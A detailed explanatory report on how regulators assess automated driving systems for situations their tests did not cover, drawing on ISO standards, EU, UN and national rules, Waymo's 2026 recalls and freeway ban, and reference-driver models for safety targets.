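# Certifying automated driving systems for situations their tests did not cover

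## What an approval decides and why tests leave situations out

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle while engaged. In most large car markets, a public authority must approve such a system before the manufacturer may put it on the road. An assessor at the authority reads the manufacturer's evidence, may run some tests, and recommends whether to approve the system. By then the system has normally passed its own tests, but in service it will also meet situations that none of those tests contained. The assessor's recommendation has to cover those situations too.

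### The system and its task

The driving task (dynamic driving task) is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The EU's legal definition, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), excludes scheduling the trip and choosing the destination. An ADS performs the driving task only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it.

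Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5 on a scale maintained by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Up to Level 2, a human driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its ODD, but someone in the vehicle, called the fallback user, must take over when the system requests it. The fallback user doesn't have to watch the road but must stay fit to drive.

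At Level 4 the system handles its own fallback. When it cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition (called a minimal risk condition in older texts), usually a stop, without anyone inside taking over the driving. A Level 4 vehicle can therefore run with only passengers in it, or empty. Level 5 would be the same, but with no limits on the ODD.

### Why testing runs out

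This report illustrates the problem with an invented company that wants to run 1,000 Level 4 driverless taxis in one city at up to 80 km/h. The company has driven 20 million test miles on public roads with its current software. All figures about the company, here and later, are made up.

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 2,000 years to drive 20 million miles. A test record of that length would still probably miss a kind of situation that turns up on average once in 50 million miles. The expected number of encounters is 20/50 = 0.4, so if encounters arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. If each of the fleet's 1,000 taxis drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 50 million miles a year and meets this situation about once a year.

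One such situation may not matter much, but traffic plausibly contains many different rare situations. If there are a thousand, each as rare as this one, the tests will have missed about 670 of them. The fleet will have roughly a thousand such encounters in its first year, about 670 of them with kinds of situation the tests missed. Doubling the test programme to 40 million miles only reduces the share of missed kinds from 67% to 45%.

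Testers can stage rare events on a track or in simulation instead of waiting for them, but the number of variants makes this difficult. If ten quantities describe a car cutting in ahead (such as its speed, the gap and the wetness of the road) and each can take ten values, there are ten billion variants. A single computer running one per second would need about 317 years, though a large cluster could finish in days. A second car with ten quantities of its own raises the number of variants to 10^20, which no cluster could get through.

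Testers can also stage only the situations that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448, the international standard on the subject, gives the example of a system that may be unable to handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is missing from its specification (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). A test plan written from the same specification will probably lack the sign too, so the tests would not reveal the omission.

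From here on, an *unseen situation* means one that matches nothing in the evidence submitted for approval, whether or not it lies inside the ODD.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. (An older series of standards, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics and software.) In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Every component works as built, but the system's perception isn't accurate enough. The standard calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition.

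The standard sorts scenarios, which are descriptions of how events in traffic unfold, by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers can work through area 2 scenario by scenario, changing the system until the risk is acceptable. They can't do this for area 3, because its scenarios are unknown, so the standard calls for a statistical argument. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the manufacturer has to show, with enough confidence, that the risk remaining from unknown hazardous scenarios (the residual risk) stays within the limits set for accepting it. The paper also repeats the standard's warning that the size of an area in the diagram represents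 the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A large area 3 full of scenarios that almost never occur can be less dangerous than a small one containing a scenario that happens every week.

How a manufacturer should demonstrate this is much less settled. The standard recommends methods such as exploring real traffic for new scenarios, testing a fleet over a long period, and varying scenario parameters systematically or at random. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review whose title abbreviates the standard's term "safety of the intended functionality", counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the residual risk. It also notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

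Long-distance road testing is the traditional method, but it scales badly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual way of deriving the required distance gives infeasible targets at higher levels of automation. It also reviews the published proposals for reducing the road testing needed. All of them had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. So the assessor has a well-defined requirement for area 3 but no agreed procedure for meeting it.

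### Who decides, and on what legal basis

An ISO standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The power to approve or refuse an automated driving system comes from vehicle law, which differs considerably between jurisdictions.

In the European Union the instrument is type approval, a permission that an authority gives before sale, after checking that a vehicle type meets the rules. The 2022 regulation covers fully automated vehicles in three uses:

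- carrying passengers or goods in a predefined area;
- driving a predefined route between fixed end points;
- automated valet parking.

The example applicant's taxis would fall under the first. For systems that still need a driver at times, the Commission relies on an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. In March 2026 the Commission amended its own rules with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the cap on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking.

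A European approval applies to a vehicle type. The manufacturer must give the approved software an identifying number, so the approval covers a particular version of the system. Member states can still regulate how such vehicles circulate and how local transport services operate them, so an applicant with a type approval may not have permission to carry passengers.

Japan also checks vehicle types before sale, through its transport ministry. Since April 2023, an operator has needed a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission as well to run a Level 4 service with no driver.

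The United States has no type approval. Under self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards by investigating defects and ordering recalls. State law largely determines whether a driverless taxi may operate on public roads, and some states, including California, require permits. The closest American counterpart to the assessor therefore works in a state permit office. NHTSA's January *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) still treats federal action on the safety and performance of automated driving systems as a matter for the future.

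Great Britain is building a two-step process under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle needs type approval and then a separate authorisation, for which it must pass a "self-driving test". To pass, it must have a feature that its makers intend to drive it autonomously, and it must be capable of driving safely and legally with that feature. The Secretary of State for Transport judges this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). Two of the draft's ten principles directly concern unseen situations. The vehicle should stay under control during unexpected events, and it should drive itself only within the limits of its design, with a strategy ready for when it risks exceeding them. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the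 law firm CMS. The government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The industry ministry will enforce it through type approval. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checking: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety file, and confirmatory tests by a third party. China had already granted conditional approvals at Level 3 before the standard, according to Cheng (2026) in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*.

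### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Legally there were two adoptions, because the forum serves two treaties with different members, although news reports treated them as a single event. An AFP report carried by CTV News describes two separate votes on identical sets of rules.

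The first vote concerned UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size and some light vehicles. Under mutual recognition, once one party has approved a vehicle type, the manufacturer can sell it in the others without further checks, so a single assessor's approval can decide for dozens of countries. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities that only receive another country's approval. The British delegate answered that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

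Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have until 30 January 2027 to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object, which means at least 13. Otherwise it is adopted and enters into force the same day, except for parties that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

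Rejection looks unlikely, since more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. Some early coverage gave a much shorter timetable. For example, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted entry into force within about a month, which the UN notice rules out.

The second vote created Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The regulation involves no mutual recognition and doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. Each party is expected to start adopting some or all of the text into its own law, and a party that cannot do so must write to the forum to explain why. China's delegate had already told the drafting group in January that a national regulation was coming, based on the draft GTR but with more detailed provisions.

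An assessor who receives an application in December 2026 therefore still decides under national or EU law. However, work on applying the UN texts in practice has begun, with a first workshop held on 15 October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### The evidence a manufacturer may bring

The UN rules provide for the following kinds of evidence, and the European and Chinese rules overlap with them heavily.

- The safety management system is the manufacturer's organisation and processes for finding, judging and reducing risk over the system's life, and auditors examine it separately from the vehicle.
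- Virtual tests count if the manufacturer can show that its simulation is credible.
- Track tests let engineers stage dangerous encounters on closed ground, with no members of the public nearby.
- Road tests show how the system copes with traffic that nobody has scripted.
- The safety case is the structured argument that ties all this evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.
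- In-service monitoring supplies records of safety-relevant events once the vehicles are carrying passengers, so the first of it reaches the authority only after the assessor has said yes.

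## Defining the operating conditions and sorting the unseen situations

An approval holds only for the conditions in the applicant's operational design domain (ODD), so an assessor has good reason to start there. Under the European Commission's rules, an ODD can restrict the place and time of day as well as the roads, weather and traffic. The application must also explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe in conditions outside the ODD.

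The manufacturer chooses the restrictions but must justify them to the authority, according to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the European Commission's guidance on its own rules (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025). The evidence must hold for the actual places in the ODD. If the manufacturer later adds a city, the authority must amend the approval and may need further tests. California regulators also review a system again when its ODD grows. In August the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a revised passenger safety plan from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo sought the approval so it could extend its driverless service to more of the state and use a new vehicle there.

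### Writing limits that a vehicle can check

ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, sorts their attributes into three classes:

- Scenery covers the road and its surroundings: road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, tunnels and bridges, and also temporary structures such as road works.
- Environmental conditions include rain, snow, wind, fog, dust, light and the quality of the data connection.
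- Dynamic elements are the moving objects, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

The classes help an applicant not to forget anything, but naming an attribute restricts nothing. For each one the assessor should require a limit, a way for the vehicle to measure whether it is within the limit, and a response for when it isn't. Part of the example applicant's ODD might look like this:

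| Attribute | Limit | Measurement | Response when exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (scenery) | Mapped city streets with speed limits up to 80 km/h | Satellite position and sensors, matched to the map | Plan no route there; if a diversion leads off the map, stop before leaving it |
| Road works (scenery) | Only where an open, marked lane leads through | Cameras and laser scanners detect cones, barriers and signs; the city's closure list gives advance notice | Slow to 20 km/h, stay outside the cones, then reroute or stop |
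| Rain (environment) | "No operation in heavy rain" | None given | None given |
| Pedestrians (moving objects) | No more than 20 on the carriageway within 30 m | Count of the people the sensors are tracking | Slow to walking pace and leave by the nearest clear street |

The rain entry is badly drafted. Britain's Met Office calls steady rain heavy above 4 mm an hour, while American meteorologists usually draw the line at about 7.6 mm. At 6 mm an hour the taxis would be inside or outside their ODD depending on whose definition the assessor picked up. (The EU regulation also mentions "heavy rain", as an example of what can bring about a critical scenario. That does no harm in a definition, but nobody can test against it.)

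Putting a number on the rain is only half of the repair, because the danger comes from what rain does to the sensors and the tyres. At 80 km/h, or 22 metres per second, a taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road needs about 60 m to stop. At 50 km/h it needs about 26 m. A better entry would tie the permitted speed to the distance at which the sensors still work:

> The taxi operates in rain of up to 6 mm an hour, averaged over five minutes by its own rain sensor. To drive at 80 km/h, it must be detecting mapped lamp posts at least 75 m away; to drive at 50 km/h, at least 35 m away. If the detection distance falls short, the taxi slows to a speed that the distance allows. If the rain exceeds the limit, it stops at the next safe and legal place, and the control centre sends no further taxis into that district until the rain has eased for 15 minutes.

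The assessor can now challenge the details. A lamp post is easier to detect than a pedestrian in dark clothes, so the applicant would have to show how well the detection distance for one predicts the detection distance for the other. The assessor can also check the rain limit against the driving record. If only 30,000 of the 20 million test miles took place in rain of between 4 and 6 mm an hour, only 0.15% of the driving tested the top third of the permitted range. Standing water needs its own entry, since a street can stay flooded long after the rain stops.

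The document also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. Treating them as permitted commits the applicant to safe behaviour around things it never considered, while treating them as excluded lets the applicant deny responsibility for any surprise after the fact. Excluding them protects people on the road only if the vehicle can tell that it has met something the document doesn't list, even though exclusion seems the more cautious rule.

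### Three kinds of unseen situation

An unseen situation may lie outside the operational design domain (ODD), combine listed elements in a new way inside it, or contain something that nobody listed. The applicant needs different evidence in each case.

A vehicle can enter conditions outside its ODD, such as a flooded road, even when its sensors work. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed, and drove on. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers 3,791 vehicles with this behaviour. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the system's approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were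 entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The applicant should estimate how often its taxis will cross each limit of the ODD, and use tests on both sides of the limit to show that the taxis detect the crossing (discussed in its own section below) and respond acceptably. The EU rules direct authorities to check some scenarios in which the system reaches an ODD boundary. The practical details of the UN rules are still being worked out. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists leaving the ODD as one reason for bringing a vehicle to a mitigated risk condition, and raises open questions about deactivating the system and recording data afterwards.

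New combinations are harder to spot because each element is familiar. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, drawing on the recall filing, describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car mishandled the officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. A test plan could include hand signals, blocked views and crossing vehicles, with good results for each, and still miss this crash.

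Some combinations involve the whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat junctions with dark traffic lights as all-way stops, where vehicles take turns. Many froze instead, and the remote staff who help stuck cars received more requests than they could handle. A track test with one dark traffic light would not have revealed this backlog of requests. Cars stood still for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

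For combinations, the applicant has to argue that the ones it tested represent the ones it didn't, and that argument depends partly on scenario coverage. The EU rules require the pass criteria to apply to all safety-relevant combinations of parameters that may occur in the approved operating conditions, and the authority chooses which combinations to test. An assessor should ask why the system behaved correctly in the tested cases. The result probably carries over to other obstructions if the taxi stays put because it has stored the officer's signal, but probably not if it stays put because it detects a raised hand.

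Some situations are missing from the ODD because nobody would have thought to list them. Suppose a leaking water main has washed away the ground under a street the applicant's taxis use. The asphalt is dry, flat and empty. A resident stands at the kerb and waves both arms to warn drivers, which looks a lot like hailing a taxi. The ODD has entries for road surfaces and for pedestrians, but none for a sound-looking road that will collapse under a car.

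The applicant can't directly test how the system handles situations missing from its list, since designing a test for one would add it to the list. But the assessor can gather indirect evidence by staging a few oddities without telling the applicant beforehand, to see whether the taxi becomes more cautious when the scene makes no sense. The applicant can also report how often its test drives still turned up something new, and how long it took to learn from each discovery. The UN rules tend toward indirect evidence too. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

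How to classify a situation depends on how finely the applicant has described the operating conditions. If the description includes an entry as broad as "obstacle on the road", almost anything becomes a new combination of listed elements. The assessor should therefore hold the applicant to the level of detail used in its tests. If a taxi was tested with cones and parked cars but not with a sagging cable, the cable should count as a new element.

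### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The first cases in Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), date from April, when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

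Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its software update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations to better identify planned closures and let remote staff help more. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

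The repair did not solve the problem. Waymo reported eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. That same day, Waymo changed its operating scope so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. On 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026).

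On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions dating from May. To return to the state's freeways, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

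Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the hand-signal problem. Rivers reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. The hand-signal update was already complete. Waymo had not finished a remedy for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

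Road works are a standard item in ISO 34503, so they hardly count as something no one listed. The spring events look more like new combinations, at least where the software drove through the cones to avoid another hazard. By autumn Waymo had thirteen entries on file, so the hazard was known. In the terms of ISO 21448, it had moved from area 3 (unknown) to area 2 (known), where developers are supposed to be able to work through it. The later incidents are therefore evidence about the repair, which failed to carry over to some of the closures that followed.

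This should make an assessor wary of a list of past failures with "fixed" beside each one. Better evidence would come from closures that developers had not looked at while making the fix, with different cone layouts, lighting and surrounding traffic. National guidance may eventually help. NHTSA has listed work zones as a possible chapter of its updated voluntary guidance, but it is taking comments on the topics until at least July 2027.

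### How an ODD can mislead

Waymo's scope change of 6 November shows a general weakness of operating limits, since a rule to avoid closures works only if the operator or the car can locate them. Planned works may appear on a list, but crews start late, move their cones or close a lane after a crash. If the car must then recognise the closure, the limit depends on the ability that was in doubt. Ice poses a similar problem, since a car may not detect how little grip it has until it brakes. The assessor should go down the measurement column and ask what happens when each measurement is wrong.

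An applicant can also remove a failure from its safety argument by narrowing its ODD on paper. Suppose the example applicant's taxis ignore a police officer in 3 of 20 track tests, and the next draft of the ODD excludes "manually directed traffic". Under the EU rules, testers leave out listed scenarios that fall outside the ODD, and the applicant must show safe control in untested conditions only when those conditions are inside it. The three failures would no longer count in the safety argument, even though police officers would still be directing traffic at the same junctions.

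The rules offer some protection by requiring the manufacturer to justify its ODD and explain what the vehicle does outside it. An assessor can add to this by requesting earlier drafts of the ODD, the test failures that preceded each change, and an estimate of how often the taxis will meet each excluded condition. A new exclusion mainly shifts the blame unless the applicant can explain what will keep the taxis out of the excluded condition.

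Conditions also change during a trip. Suppose rain crosses the applicant's limit 40 times a year, each time with 600 taxis on the road that set out in permitted weather. That makes 24,000 departures from the ODD a year. If the rain sensor misses one departure in a hundred, taxis carry on outside the approved conditions 240 times a year. In each storm, the other 594 taxis look for somewhere to stop at about the same time. A response that works for one taxi on a test track may block streets when the whole fleet uses it, so the applicant should have to show that it works at fleet scale, probably in simulation.

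### The case for narrow ODDs

A narrow ODD concentrates the evidence. An assessor learns more about a city from twenty million test miles driven there than from the same number spread over ten cities. Lower speeds also help, because a car at 50 km/h has only about 40% of the kinetic energy it has at 80 km/h and stops in less than half the distance. Regulators have used this approach for years. The California DMV (2023), for example, let Mercedes-Benz offer an automated driving system to the public only on designated highways and under certain conditions. A company can widen the limits as evidence accumulates.

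Excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't always keep a taxi from encountering it. A taxi whose ODD excludes floods and roadworks must still do something when they appear. Narrowing the ODD therefore works much better for some attributes than for others. An operator decides which roads its taxis use and how fast they go, so a ban on freeways does keep them off freeways. But the operator doesn't decide where lanes will close, so for conditions like these the assessor should want evidence of competent behaviour even if the ODD excludes them.

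Narrowing the operating conditions can also move risk elsewhere. If the example applicant gave up its 80 km/h roads, the taxis would make the same journeys on slower streets, with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians per mile. The applicant would have to show evidence for those extra miles too.

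## Setting the level of safety the system must reach

The ODD defines where the taxis may drive, but the assessor also needs to know how safely they must drive there. Authorities can require that the system be free from unreasonable risk, that it drive as safely as a competent and careful human, that it lead to fewer casualties overall than there would be without it, or that it stay within a numerical rate of harm. In practice, they combine these requirements.

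### What each target demands

"Freedom from unreasonable risk" sets a level of safety only once "unreasonable" is defined. Under the European Commission's rules, risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The older UN rule for lane-keeping systems on motorways, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), uses a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle as the comparison. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the UN wording for both, but the EU comparison can be less strict because ordinary manual driving includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If such drivers caused half of all serious crashes, a system could pass the EU comparison with roughly twice the crash rate that the UN comparison allows.

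Both definitions allow some risk to remain. Nolte and colleagues point out that making a vehicle cautious enough to eliminate risk would sacrifice the mobility it is meant to provide. Harm in unseen situations counts towards the overall level of risk, but the definition can't be used to find out how much of that harm there will be. In the United States, "unreasonable risk" is a statutory standard, as Consumer Reports (2026) noted in comments to NHTSA. Because NHTSA acts after the fact, it tends to judge an unseen situation only once a vehicle has encountered it.

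The UN rules of June 2026 add a human standard. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An assessor can apply this standard to a single event as well as to a total. In any situation on the road, the assessor can ask what a good driver would have done, though the answer may be hard to find.

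Requiring fewer casualties overall is more lenient towards unseen situations, because a system can handle them badly and still pass if it prevents enough injuries elsewhere. Whether total casualties fall also depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. If the example applicant's taxis mostly attract people who used to take the bus, the taxis could be safer than private cars and still add casualties.

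An automated driving system that is only as safe as human drivers may not satisfy the public. In a December 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars, and 3% wanted looser ones.

### One death in ten million hours

Under the EU rules, manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account crash data, the performance of careful manual driving and the state of technology. The suggested figure, given in a footnote, is 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, based on crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The European Commission calls the figure indicative and lets a manufacturer use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable. The Commission's amendment of March 2026 left the footnote unchanged.

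The figure amounts to one death in 10 million hours. Converting that to a distance requires an average speed. If the example taxis average 30 km/h, including stops at traffic lights, 10 million hours correspond to 300 million km, or about 186 million miles. At an average of 60 km/h, the distance doubles. A slower service may therefore cause more deaths per kilometre and still meet the target. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, explains that the EU chose an hourly rate to avoid the influence of speed. But any comparison of the target with crash statistics per kilometre still depends on speed.

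The assessor should also define what counts as an hour of operation. If the taxis wait at the kerb with the system switched on for as long as they drive, counting the waiting time doubles the number of deaths allowed.

At 30 km/h, the fleet's 50 million miles a year take about 2.7 million hours. The target then allows 0.27 deaths a year, or one about every 3.7 years. The 20 million test miles take about 1.07 million hours, in which a system exactly on target would cause 0.11 deaths on average. Even a system three times as dangerous would have a 73% chance of completing them without a death, so finishing them without one can't show that a system meets the target (a later section gives the miles needed).

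The target does give the assessor a limit for unseen situations. In its first year, the fleet would encounter about 670 situations of kinds that the tests had missed. Even if all of the 0.27 deaths that the target allows occurred in those encounters, no more than one encounter in 2,500 could be fatal. Deaths in ordinary traffic would lower that limit further. The applicant cannot measure this rate directly, but it can at least explain why it believes its taxis would stay within the limit.

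### A reference driver for a car cutting in

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Engineers can decide which collisions are preventable by simulating a reference driver, a defined model of a competent and careful human, in the same situation. The regulation offers two such models for three scenarios: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or a car ahead brakes suddenly.

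In a cut-in, the simulated driver in "performance model 1" starts to perceive a risk when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, because cars normally drift about that far. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds, and never swerves.

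Suppose a vehicle is closing on the other car at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s) and the other car keeps its speed. The gap shrinks as follows:

| Phase | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

While the braking builds up, the closing speed falls from 5.56 to 3.28 m/s. Full braking removes the rest while the gap closes by another 3.28²/(2 × 7.6) = 0.7 m. If the gap is at least 10 m when the other car strays from its normal track, the reference driver avoids the collision, so the system must avoid it too. Below 10 m, the collision counts as unpreventable by human standards, although UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of these.

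The EU rules for driverless vehicles are stricter in this scenario. For a vehicle with belted passengers, they assume a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up and a deceleration of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a collision if it is more than 0.71 seconds away when the other car is 30 cm into the lane. That is a gap of about 3.9 m. (The rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.)

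The two gaps are measured at different moments, so they have to be converted before they can be compared. If the other car is 1.8 m wide, its lane is 3.5 m wide and it moves sideways at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.78 seconds to get from the edge of its normal track to 30 cm inside the taxi's lane. The gap shrinks by 4.3 m in that time. At that point, the UN reference driver needs a gap of 5.7 m to avoid a crash, while the EU rule requires the taxi to avoid one from 3.9 m. With a gap of 5 m, the UN reference driver would crash and an EU-approved taxi would have to avoid the crash, so for this scenario the EU effectively holds machines to a higher standard than the UN's model of a human driver.

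### How well the models match careful drivers

The regulation's "performance model 2", the fuzzy safety model, can brake gently before an emergency develops. It calculates a comfortable gap and a shorter, unsafe one, and brakes harder as the actual gap moves from the first towards the second. For example, a vehicle may be travelling at 60 km/h when a car 35 m ahead, travelling at 40 km/h, starts moving into its lane. A collision is more than six seconds away, so model 1 does nothing. If the car's sideways movement suggests that the paths will meet, the fuzzy model already brakes at about 2.2 m/s². It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² when the danger becomes critical.

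Researchers at the EU's Joint Research Centre proposed the fuzzy model and compared it with three others in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). The fuzzy model classified real traffic data best. Anticipation considerably reduced the number of scenarios that counted as unpreventable, so a system judged against the fuzzy model must avoid more crashes.

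An independent test was less favourable to both UN models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in on a volunteer driver in the United States, then replaced the driver with each model. Model 1 braked later than the human in 27 events, crashing in three of them, and didn't respond at all in four more. The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 events, often much earlier. Olleja and colleagues concluded that model 1 does not behave like a competent and careful driver, and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

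The sample is small and somewhat biased against the models, since a near-crash is by definition one in which the human driver avoided a collision. Still, an assessor relying on model 1 could classify a crash as unpreventable when ordinary drivers had avoided it.

Waymo uses its own reference driver, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict). In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe the model's response time, which is fitted to data from attentive human drivers. The model responds faster when a surprising event develops quickly than when it builds up slowly. It also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, an advantage no real driver has. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON replaced the road user who had to react to someone else's surprising action, and prevented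 84% of the serious injury risk.

This result suggests that NIEON is a demanding benchmark, though it can't be compared directly with the result for the UN models because the events were so different. Kusano and colleagues say that no human drives at NIEON's level all the time, since everybody looks away from the road now and then. But Waymo can make the test easier or harder by changing NIEON's response time, so an assessor should ask what value was chosen and what the results are with a driver who responds faster.

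### Scenes that need interpreting first

A reaction-time model must define when the reaction time begins. In UN model 1, it can begin when a car drifts out of its track or brakes harder than 5 m/s². In NIEON, it begins when the surprising event starts.

In the street undermined by a leaking water main, no event marks when a driver should start to react. The asphalt looks sound, and a resident waving from the kerb doesn't cross any defined threshold for danger. One careful driver might slow down because people seldom wave both arms at traffic without a reason, while another might think the resident wanted a taxi. To simulate the reference driver, an engineer would first have to decide when the danger should have become clear, and this decision would largely determine the result.

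A reaction-time model can also class a crash as unpreventable when a bad decision led to it. The Waymo car that moved off once traffic hid the police officer who had stopped it collided with another vehicle. If that vehicle had become visible one second before the impact, a driver who needs 1.15 seconds to start braking could not have avoided it. A simulation that began at that moment would therefore class the crash as unpreventable, even though a competent driver would have stayed where the officer had stopped them.

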